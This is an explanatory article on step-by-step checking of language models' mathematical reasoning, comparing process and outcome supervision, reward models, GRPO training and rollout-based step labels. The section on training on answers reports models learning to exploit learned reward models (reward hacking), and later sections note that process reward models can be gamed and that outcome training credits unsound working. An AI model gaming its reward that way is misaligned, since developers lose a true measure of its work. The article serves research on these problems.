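# Step-by-step checking and error diagnosis in language models' mathematics, and whether it carries over to optimization models

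## What does it mean to check reasoning step by step?

Step-by-step checking means judging each line of a written solution instead of only the final answer. Researchers apply it mainly to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models usually write out their working before answering a mathematics question, because doing so makes the answer more likely to be right. The working can still be wrong when the answer is right. The model may have memorised or guessed the answer, or made two mistakes that cancel each other out.

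### A right answer from two mistakes

In an invented problem, a gardener puts up a straight fence 40 metres long, with a post every 5 metres, including one at each end. Posts cost 6 dollars each, and the gardener has a voucher for 10 dollars off. How much is the bill?

The bill is 44 dollars, since nine posts cost 54 dollars and the voucher takes off 10. Now suppose a language model produces this solution:

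| Step | Line of the solution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ÷ 5 = 8, so the posts divide the fence into 8 gaps. | Right |
| 2 | The gardener therefore needs 8 posts. | Wrong: 8 gaps need 9 posts |
| 3 | 8 posts at 6 dollars each cost 54 dollars. | Wrong: 8 × 6 = 48 |
| 4 | With the voucher, the bill is 54 − 10 = 44 dollars. | Follows from step 3, and gives the right answer |

The solution gets full credit if only its answer is marked, but it fails at step 2 if each step is checked. Its two errors cancel because the missing post lowered the bill by 6 dollars and the multiplication mistake raised it by 6 dollars. For a 60-metre fence, the same reasoning with correct multiplication would leave the gardener one post short.

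Step 4 is tricky to mark because its subtraction is correct but starts from a false line. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an early DeepMind study, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the first step with a major mistake, then labelled that step and every later one incorrect, which would include step 4. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, from OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used labels only up to the first incorrect step, so step 4 would have none. Under both rules, the first error is at step 2.

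People also have to agree on what counts as a mistake. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted only false claims as errors. Under their rules, a solution can abandon an approach or leave a plausible claim unproved without error, but a false equation is an error even if it was written while exploring. They had physicists and a pair of debating language models label the same physics solutions independently. The physicists and the models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both identified a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. Even careful step labels therefore involve a good deal of judgement.

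### The vocabulary

A *step* is one unit of a written solution, usually a line or a paragraph, that a reader can judge right or wrong. *Outcome supervision* is training or scoring based only on whether the final answer is right, while *process supervision* is based on each step of the reasoning.

Either kind of supervision can produce a reward model, a model that scores another model's work. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from final-answer labels to score a solution. In its training data, the fence solution would be labeled "correct" despite its bad steps, a weakness that Lightman and colleagues acknowledged in their own ORM. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores or labels each step. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. One low step score is therefore enough to give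 the whole solution a low score. If a PRM gave the four fence steps scores of 0.98, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.90, the solution would score about 0.004.

A *trace error* is a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right. The fence solution has two. Uesato and colleagues reported trace errors separately from wrong answers because wrong answers are easy to find with an answer key, while trace errors can't be found that way. They gave the example of a tutoring program, which can easily discard solutions with wrong answers but might well show a student one that reaches the right answer through wrong steps.

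A *rollout* is one continuation of a partial solution, sampled from a model until it reaches a final answer. Sampling is random, so ten rollouts from the end of step 1 may all take different routes. If the partial solution is empty, the rollout is a complete attempt at the problem. *Best-of-N* means sampling N complete solutions and keeping the one that a scorer ranks highest. Experiments are needed to tell whether a PRM picks better solutions than an ORM.

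### How right answers come out of wrong working

Strong models also make trace errors. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection designed to be hard for current systems. Of these solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 had the right answer but a false step in the working. About one in six right answers therefore had unsound working. This figure is somewhat uncertain because the lead author decided the final label for 16 of the 24.

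Unsound reasoning can also reach a correct answer without mistakes cancelling out. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a small model trained on final answers alone and sorts its correct answers with unsound reasoning into six groups. In some cases, the error doesn't affect the answer. For example, the model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. In others, an invalid method happens to work for the particular numbers, as when someone "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes. The group that gave the paper its title consists of solutions that go through confused working and then state the correct expression without deriving it.

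Memory probably explains many of these jumps. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them 83% of the time for problems with a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems where the model had reached the correct answer through other kinds of unsound reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that better models are less likely to reach right answers through bad reasoning. Earlier researchers had reported that the gap between right answers and right reasoning widened as models grew. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found the opposite, with the smallest gap in the best and largest models. Mang and colleagues saw a similar ordering on 32 questions chosen because the small model had only got them right by bad reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in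 4 of its 29 right answers, compared with 12 of 25 for the lighter o4-mini. Because those questions were picked to provoke the problem, the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The physics results suggest that the gap has not closed on hard material.

A solution can also be unsatisfactory without containing a false step. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until one set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaced the number theory that the question was meant to test. They estimate that such shortcuts lie behind 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers for which various frontier models received credit. Since every line of such a search may be true,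 a step checker that looks for false statements would pass it, and these percentages don't measure how often traces contain errors.

### Training on answers

Developers also use marking by answer to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare the final answer with a known one without anyone reading the working. DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model this way in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarding it for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. The model's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

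The procedure was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe as still widely used. For each question the model produces a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's case. Each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*, and the procedure compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

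Here *G* is the number of attempts, std is the standard deviation, and *A* is the attempt's advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, while limiting how far the model can move at once and how far it can drift from a reference copy. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. An older method, PPO, commonly gets its baseline from a second network about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

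Each attempt gets a single advantage, which applies to all of its tokens. In a group with four right answers, the fence solution would get +1.73, the same as the sound solutions, and training would make "the gardener therefore needs 8 posts" more likely along with the rest of the solution. The obvious remedy is to reward each step separately, but DeepSeek-AI decided against this and against using any learned reward model for reasoning tasks. It had seen models in large-scale training learn to exploit such reward models, raising their scores without improving their work, which is known as reward hacking.

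### Three uses, and perhaps three checkers

People want step checks for choosing among answers, for training models, and for showing a person where a solution fails. A checker that does one of these jobs well can do another badly.

To select among solutions, a checker only has to rank one with the right answer first. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared PRMs trained on labels from different sources. One learned from Monte Carlo labels, which a program computes from the share of rollouts from a step that reach the right answer, and another learned from human labels. The researchers used each PRM to choose among eight solutions. They also measured its first-error F1, which combines how often a checker locates the first wrong step in faulty solutions with how often it recognizes that a solution has no wrong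 step.

| Source of the PRM's labels | Accuracy choosing among 8 solutions (%) | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The Monte Carlo PRM was one point more accurate at choosing among the eight answers, but its F1 for finding the first error was much lower. The accuracy gain is small, and taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than both. The F1 gap is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues point out that best-of-N is scored by final answers, so a PRM's score does not suffer when it picks a solution with bad working and a right answer, such as the fence solution.

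Training requires a better checker than selection does, since the model learns from the scores of all its attempts, including the mediocre ones. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares two checkers for software tasks that improved selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When their scores were used as rewards, one gave steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The failing checker was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones across the whole range. It was also badly calibrated, so its scores did not match the real chances of success. If a checker is well calibrated, attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed about nine times in ten. These were early, small-scale checkers that scored complete programming attempts, so the result applies to mathematical steps only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, because training uses the size of a score whether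 it is given to a whole attempt or a single step.

A model can also learn to exploit the process reward model (PRM) that scores its steps, which was DeepSeek's concern. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that rewards for final answers are reliable but sparse, while a PRM gives feedback at every step but can be biased or gamed. Exploitation is less of a risk when a PRM is used once, to choose among finished solutions, than when a model trains against it for thousands of rounds.

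A person who wants to know where a solution fails needs to know which line is wrong, and preferably what kind of mistake it contains, so a single score for the whole solution is of little help. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) treats locating and categorising errors as essential to educational feedback tools. In a classroom, those errors are made by people. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) measured how predictable erroneous steps were to a language model, on a scale where a higher figure means a more expected step. The average was 0.11 for real students' errors and 0.33 for errors made by language models. Measurements with two other language models also found the students' errors less predictable. A checker trained on language models' errors may therefore be poorly prepared for students' errors.

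Step-by-step checking is harder to apply to optimization models. An optimization model states a decision problem, such as which lorries should serve which shops, as variables to choose, constraints to respect and an objective to maximise or minimise. A program called a solver then computes the best choice. If a constraint is left out but the best choice happens to satisfy it anyway, the optimal value does not change, so the final number can be right despite the error, as with the missing fence post. Constraints also need not follow from one another like lines of a calculation, so it is not obvious what the "first wrong step" would be.

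## Does checking every step beat checking only the answer?

In most experiments, step supervision has produced sounder reasoning than answer supervision. It is less clear whether it also produces more correct answers. Results from the two founding experiments, in 2022 and 2023, seem to conflict on this, and theorists have since asked whether enough graded answers could make step labels unnecessary.

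### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in two ways on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One version learned from answers. It saw five worked examples, attempted each training problem 96 times and then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer, over several rounds. The other version learned to imitate the full solutions that people had written for the dataset. This counts as process supervision because the human solutions show every step, although nobody marks the model's own steps.

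The researchers also trained reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned from final answers. The process reward model (PRM) learned from 9,856 step labels, which people produced by looking for the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Because this set was small, the researchers started the PRM's training from the finished ORM. To measure trace errors, raters checked the steps of 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system.

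| Training of the solver | Method of choosing | Wrong answers (%) | Trace errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions, then right answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
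| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

With the same method of choosing solutions, the two kinds of training came within two points of each other on final answers. The answer-trained model needed only one to four tokens of label per question instead of hundreds, but it made more errors in its working. With an ORM choosing, its trace error rate was 12.4%, against 4.4% for the model that imitated human solutions.

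The ranges in brackets show how far the raters disagreed. The lower figure counts only errors that both raters marked, and the upper figure counts errors that either marked. The ranges for 12.4% and 3.4% overlap, so the sizes of the gaps are unreliable, but their direction was the same with majority voting and with the ORM.

High trace error seems to come more from training on hardly any human solutions than from rewarding final answers. Uesato and colleagues describe 12.4% as the best trace error for reinforcement directly on final answers, but their model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on right answers reached 3.7%.

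The ORM was a fairly good step checker. Over all the steps in a validation set of 162 solutions, its judgements agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. This is probably because the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer internally. For the model that had seen only five worked examples, basing rewards on ORM scores instead of right answers cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels. The researchers warned that this may not happen outside mathematics, where bad steps are more likely to lead to a good outcome.

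### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a much harder set that includes competition problems. They used the same solver throughout, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and compared only the reward models that chose among its solutions. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. The resulting training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the researchers moved 4,500 from the usual test set into training and tested on the remaining 500.

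When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased.

Lightman and colleagues point out that this comparison was unfair in two ways. First, the reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, roughly ten times as many as the PRM's. The PRM's set was chosen to be instructive, so labellers mostly saw wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM rated highly. In the main phase of labelling, only 13.2% of solutions reached the correct answer. Second, the ORM's labels were less reliable, because some solutions with bad working were labelled correct when their final answers matched the answer key.

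Repeating the human labelling under matched conditions would have cost too much, so the researchers used the large PRM as a substitute labeller. They trained small reward models, starting from base models with about 200 times less pretraining compute, on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it judged wrong;
- one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step;
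- one label per solution from the answer key.

The step labels gave the best results at every training set size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second and the answer key third. The comparison between the first two is the most informative because the same labeller judged the same solutions. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a sound solution, but the step labels also give the position of the first mistake in a faulty one, so that position must explain the gain. The gap between the large PRM's whole-solution labels and the answer key shows the separate harm from rewarding right answers reached by bad working.

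The researchers also used the substitute labeller to test active learning, their method of choosing which solutions to label. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions sent for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. Each label was about 2.6 times as useful as with random selection, an estimate based on the slopes of two fitted lines. Retraining the small PRM along the way was unstable and brought no further gain, although it should have helped.

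Recent examinations in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics tested whether the PRM had learned something specific to MATH. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the PRM was right on 72.9% of 234 questions, the ORM on 63.8% and majority voting on 61.3%. The ORM did worse than majority voting in calculus, chemistry and physics, so its overall lead over majority voting came entirely from the competition questions. Each subject had only 45 to 84 questions, so the overall figures are more reliable.

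### Why the two experiments differ

The experiments measured different things. Uesato and colleagues found that step supervision mainly reduced trace errors (mistakes in the working). Lightman and colleagues scored their reward models only by final answers, so their result shows that step labels help find right answers, but not how often the chosen solutions had sound working.

Problem difficulty probably matters too. A wrong answer is a useful warning on an easy problem, where most attempts are sound, but it gives little information on a hard one, where nearly every attempt has a mistake somewhere. If a ten-step solution fails, the first mistake could be in any of the ten steps, and an ORM has to infer which one from many other examples. Lightman and colleagues think this is why step labels helped so much on MATH.

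They also had about 80 times as many human step labels. Their small-scale results suggest that a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision perform about equally well, which matches the 14.1% and 14.8% error rates on GSM8K. Process supervision performs better as the number of step labels grows. This reconciles the two studies fairly well, but nobody varied difficulty and the number of labels separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

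### Could enough answers replace step labels?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that step labels may have no large statistical advantage over outcome labels. In their setting, every step has a true reward. A learner with process supervision receives each reward, while a learner with outcome supervision receives only the total. Both learners start with a fixed collection of solutions from one policy (a rule for choosing the next step) and use those solutions to search for a better policy.

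The learner with totals can try to recover the step rewards. It searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals, then uses that function as if it were a PRM. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function $\hat r$ estimates the value of any policy π with an error of at most about

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

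*J*(π) is the policy's true expected total, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the expected total under the fitted rewards, *H* is the number of steps, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and *n* is the number of solutions collected by the old policy, π_off. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Collecting four times as many solutions halves the bound.

The term *C*_sa measures coverage, or how well the old solutions represent what the new policy would do:

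$$C_{\mathsf{sa}}=\max_{h,\,s,\,a}\;\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s,a \text{ at step } h)}{P_{\text{old}}(s,a \text{ at step } h)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the new policy reaches state *s* at step *h* and takes action *a* there, and the denominator is the same probability for the old policy. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, the old policy chose by tossing a coin, and the new one always takes the first option. If the state is only the step number, the old data include the new policy's choice half the time at every step, so *C*_sa is 2. But the old policy would produce the new policy's whole sequence only once in 2²⁰ attempts, so the same ratio for complete solutions is about a million. The theorem shows that the smaller ratio is enough for outcome supervision, which many theorists had thought depended on the larger one.

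It is surprising that this works, because fitted rewards that are too high at one step and too low at another can still give the right total. The proof relies on many solutions passing through the same state, with different beginnings and endings that occur in many combinations. If the errors varied much among the beginnings, errors in the endings could not cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong.

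This argument fits language models poorly. A model's state is normally all the text so far, so two solutions share a state only if they begin with exactly the same words. In the 20-step example, *C*_sa would therefore rise from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage become essentially the same when a model works token by token. The result would be more useful if different wordings of the same partial solution could count as one state.

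The theorem also allows large practical differences. For a fixed error, the number of solutions in the bound grows with the cube of *H*, so doubling the number of steps could require eight times as much data. The theorem also assumes that the data already exist, whereas reinforcement learning usually collects new attempts as the model changes. Finally, the theorem concerns only the total reward. If that total records only whether the answer is right, a model that always reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets a perfect score, so the theorem guarantees nothing about trace errors.

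Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards computed from rollouts, as in many automatic labelling methods. Rewarding a step for its advantage, meaning how much it changes the expected result, preserves the best policy, but rewarding it for the expected result itself can lead to a policy whose total reward is at least a third below the maximum.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to learners that collect data as they go. Their algorithm needs only total rewards and still learns efficiently under a similar coverage condition. They also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters when learning from totals, but not when learning from step rewards. Outcome supervision can therefore be much harder than step supervision even when a solution is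 short.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models reasoning as a process in which each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. If 85% of the signal survives each step, about 20% is left after ten steps and less than 1% after thirty. The data needed to learn about early steps from final answers then grows exponentially with the length of the solution. Emadi assumes a setting in which the coverage number also grows exponentially with length, so this finding is consistent with Jia and colleagues' result, but it makes that result least reassuring for long chains of reasoning.

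Emadi separately objects to adding up step rewards because a model trained on the sum may learn to be mostly right when the task requires every step to be right. A 100-step solution with 99% accuracy at each step has 99 correct steps on average, but only a 37% chance of having no mistakes if errors are independent.

### Newer experiments with small models

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared outcome and process rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on GSM8K with GRPO. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched those in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. They also tried three mixtures of the two rewards.

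| Reward | Right answers (%) | Trace validity, 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.73 | 0.22 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10 | 0.60 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40 | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.75 | 0.40 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30 | not reported |

Process rewards gave ten points more accuracy than outcome rewards, a larger difference than in the 2022 experiment on the same dataset. But each result comes from one training run, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

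The model trained only on process rewards, however, had the least valid traces of all, even though the paper's abstract says process rewards produce more valid steps. Its solutions also differed most in length from the reference, and a language model judge found frequent contradictions in them. This is probably because the reward checked whether numbers matched, not whether one step followed from another. It would also have penalized a valid solution that took a different route. Adding a small share of outcome reward seems to have kept the solutions coherent, but 45 questions are too few to be sure.

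Another comparison tested whether models follow the reasoning a problem requires when a familiar shortcut is available. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, changed the rules of arithmetic in MATH problems, for example by putting addition before multiplication. A model could get the answer right only by following the new rule. On ordinary problems, outcome and process supervision were within two points of each other for all three models tested. On the altered problems, the gap was much larger:

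| Model | Outcome supervision (%) | Process supervision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.14 | 58.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.64 | 73.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.03 | 36.78 |

The outcome-supervised models sometimes restated the new rule and then calculated in the usual order. The paper also gives a proof that outcome training favours shortcuts, but the proof assumes that a shortcut predicts the reward as well as real reasoning does and is much easier to learn, so the conclusion is not surprising. The experiment is better evidence, though it used small models and an artificial shortcut.

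### Right answers to olympiad problems

On harder mathematics, the gap between right answers and sound reasoning can be very large. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built MathOlympiadEval from 204 competition problems, of which 146 ask for a definite answer and the rest for a proof. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards, generated the solutions. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning in three rounds.

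| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Sound among right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 53.8 |
| International olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0.0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, an online collection | 56 | 52 | 57.7 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 49.6 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but reasoned soundly on only 39.7%. The paper's text describes 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions as flawed, but that figure is the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning.

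Part of this gap comes from the students' strict standard, which required every step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps. About a third of the flawed solutions in the whole dataset were guesses, in which a model might try a few cases, notice a pattern and state it as the answer. Such a solution may contain no false claims, so it could pass under the rule Yeadon and colleagues used for physics. Most of the other flawed solutions had logical errors.

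*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* describes an earlier analysis of 455 shortlisted olympiad problems in which the rates were even lower. Only 12.5% of o1's right answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's had fully correct solutions, and none of DeepSeek-R1's did. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

Rates on other material are far lower. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 solutions with correct answers (6.6%) had a process score of 3 or less. But the scoring rubric mainly measured how many of the expected steps a solution covered, so a solution could score well despite a poorly justified step or lose marks for using an unusual but valid method.

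MathOlympiadEval shows that outcome-trained models can reason badly while scoring well, but it includes no step-trained models for comparison. Guo and colleagues used it to test whether a checker should read solutions one step at a time. They asked four language models to identify flawed solutions, either by judging the whole solution at once or by judging each step separately, with and without a list of error types to look for. The scores below are F1 for detecting flawed solutions, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the checker flags.

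| Checker | Whole solution | Whole solution, with error list | Each step | Each step, with error list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

Without the list, judging each step helped three of the four checkers and slightly hurt Gemini. With the list, judging each step helped all four, but Gemini gained less than one point. For every checker except o1-mini, adding the list to a whole-solution check helped more than splitting the solution into steps.

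## Where do step labels come from, and what do they measure?

Training a process reward model (PRM) requires many thousands of labeled steps. The labels can come from people, rollouts, a language model acting as a judge, or formal proof tools. People, judges and proof tools assess whether a step is correct. Rollouts instead measure how often a model that continues from the step reaches the right answer.

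### Human labels

In PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset from Lightman and colleagues, a neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, with only calculations that were easy to verify. A positive step met the same conditions and also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative, so even a true statement could get a negative label if it depended on a calculation that was hard to check. The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding how to treat doubtful steps. When they later scored whole solutions, counting neutral steps as correct worked best.

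Labellers saw the final answer but not a worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. Before the main phase, they had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers included more test questions during the work and removed labellers whose quality dropped too much.

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers compared several possible next steps and could write their own if all were bad. This often led to long runs of neutral steps that made little progress. Labellers were then given complete solutions instead, and stopped at the first negative step. One reason for stopping there was to limit their work. A labeller without an answer key has to look for a first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording its position takes little extra effort. The other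 reason was to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because labels after the first mistake would have given process supervision a further advantage.

Human labels are expensive, and annotators often disagree. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that 30% of the solutions annotated for ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, were discarded because agreement was too low.

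### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labeller with a program. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a language model called the completer continues the solution *N* times from the end of step *t*, and the program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

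The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise, so $c_t$ is the share of rollouts that succeed, which is the soft label. The hard label is "correct" if at least one rollout succeeds and "incorrect" if none does. If 3 of 8 rollouts succeed, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is "correct".

The fence problem shows how this can go wrong. The right bill was 44 dollars, and the solution reached it through two mistakes that cancelled out. With invented rollout counts, the labels might look like this:

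| Step | Is it correct? | Successful rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The posts divide the fence into 8 gaps | Yes | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Correct |
| 2. The gardener needs 8 posts | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Correct |
| 3. 8 posts at 6 dollars cost 54 dollars | No | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct |

After step 2, two rollouts account for the post at each end of the fence, go back to nine posts and get the right bill. After step 3, a rollout only has to subtract the 10-dollar voucher, so nearly all of them succeed. All three steps get the hard label "correct", and step 3, the false multiplication, has the highest soft label.

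The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where a sound step can get the label "incorrect" because the completer can't finish the problem from there.

To test their labels, Wang and colleagues marked by hand 160 steps from GSM8K, a grade-school dataset. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell as they added more rollouts, because a hard label counts a step as correct if even one rollout succeeds. If a completer recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one rollout recovers is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Soft labels don't have this problem, and theirs moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew.

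The 86% figure probably overstates the quality of the labels in the training data. That dataset was built with a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight rollouts per step, and it included problems from the much harder MATH collection. Smaller completers gave worse labels, as did completers that hadn't trained on the questions beforehand.

### Correctness and the chance of success

More rollouts make $c_t$ a better estimate of the probability that this particular completer will reach the right answer, but not of whether the step is true. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare a PRM trained on rollouts to a value model, the reinforcement learning term for a model that predicts future success. A value model is useful for deciding which partial solution to continue but less suitable for identifying which line is wrong, because a true step may not lead to the answer and a flawed one may be easy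 to repair.

Rollout labels also change with the completer. A step's correctness can't depend on which model continues from it, so this is another sign that rollouts measure something other than correctness. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two completers of similar size label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. The completers gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps, and agreed less on longer solutions.

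*SCAN* (2025) attributes most misjudged steps to the completer's limitations. A stronger completer should fail less often after a correct step, but it should also correct more of the wrong ones, so more wrong steps would be labeled "correct". *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses both kinds of error by first adjusting labels where a rollout has corrected an earlier mistake, then refining doubtful labels during training.

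In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) confirmed that recovery happens in practice. They sampled 1,000 steps from PRM800K and found that some that people had marked as wrong still had successful rollouts. To correct for this, they divided the success rate after a step by the success rate from the question alone, and called the step correct only if the ratio was above 0.5. They also used the completer's token probabilities instead of simply counting successes.

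Ignoring that refinement, suppose 4 of 8 rollouts succeed from the fence question alone, a rate of 0.5. Step 1 has a ratio of 0.375/0.5 = 0.75 and is still labelled "correct". Step 2 has a ratio of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so it is now labelled "incorrect", as it should be. But step 3 has a ratio of 1.75 and is labelled "correct" despite its mistake. Comparing with the starting rate helps when a mistake makes success less likely, but not when a mistake leads to the right answer.

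### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Labeling steps with rollouts costs less than paying people to do it, but it still takes a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to label roughly a million steps, with eight rollouts per step.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the cost with a method called OmegaPRM. It uses binary search, like opening a dictionary in the middle to find a word. Suppose a solution with a wrong answer has 16 steps and its first error is at step 11:

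1. The completer starts from the end of step 8. Some rollouts succeed, so the search assumes that the first eight steps are sound.
2. From the end of step 12 no rollout succeeds, so the error must be in steps 9 to 12.
3. From the end of step 10 some rollouts succeed, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. From the end of step 11 none succeeds, so step 11 is the first error.

With eight rollouts per step tested, this takes 4 × 8 = 32 rollouts, while testing all 16 steps would take 128. In general, for *M* steps with *k* rollouts each, the number of rollouts falls from about *kM* to about *k* log₂ *M*. The researchers aimed to cut each solution into about 16 pieces of similar length, rather than splitting it at line breaks. The resulting steps were similar in length to those in earlier datasets.

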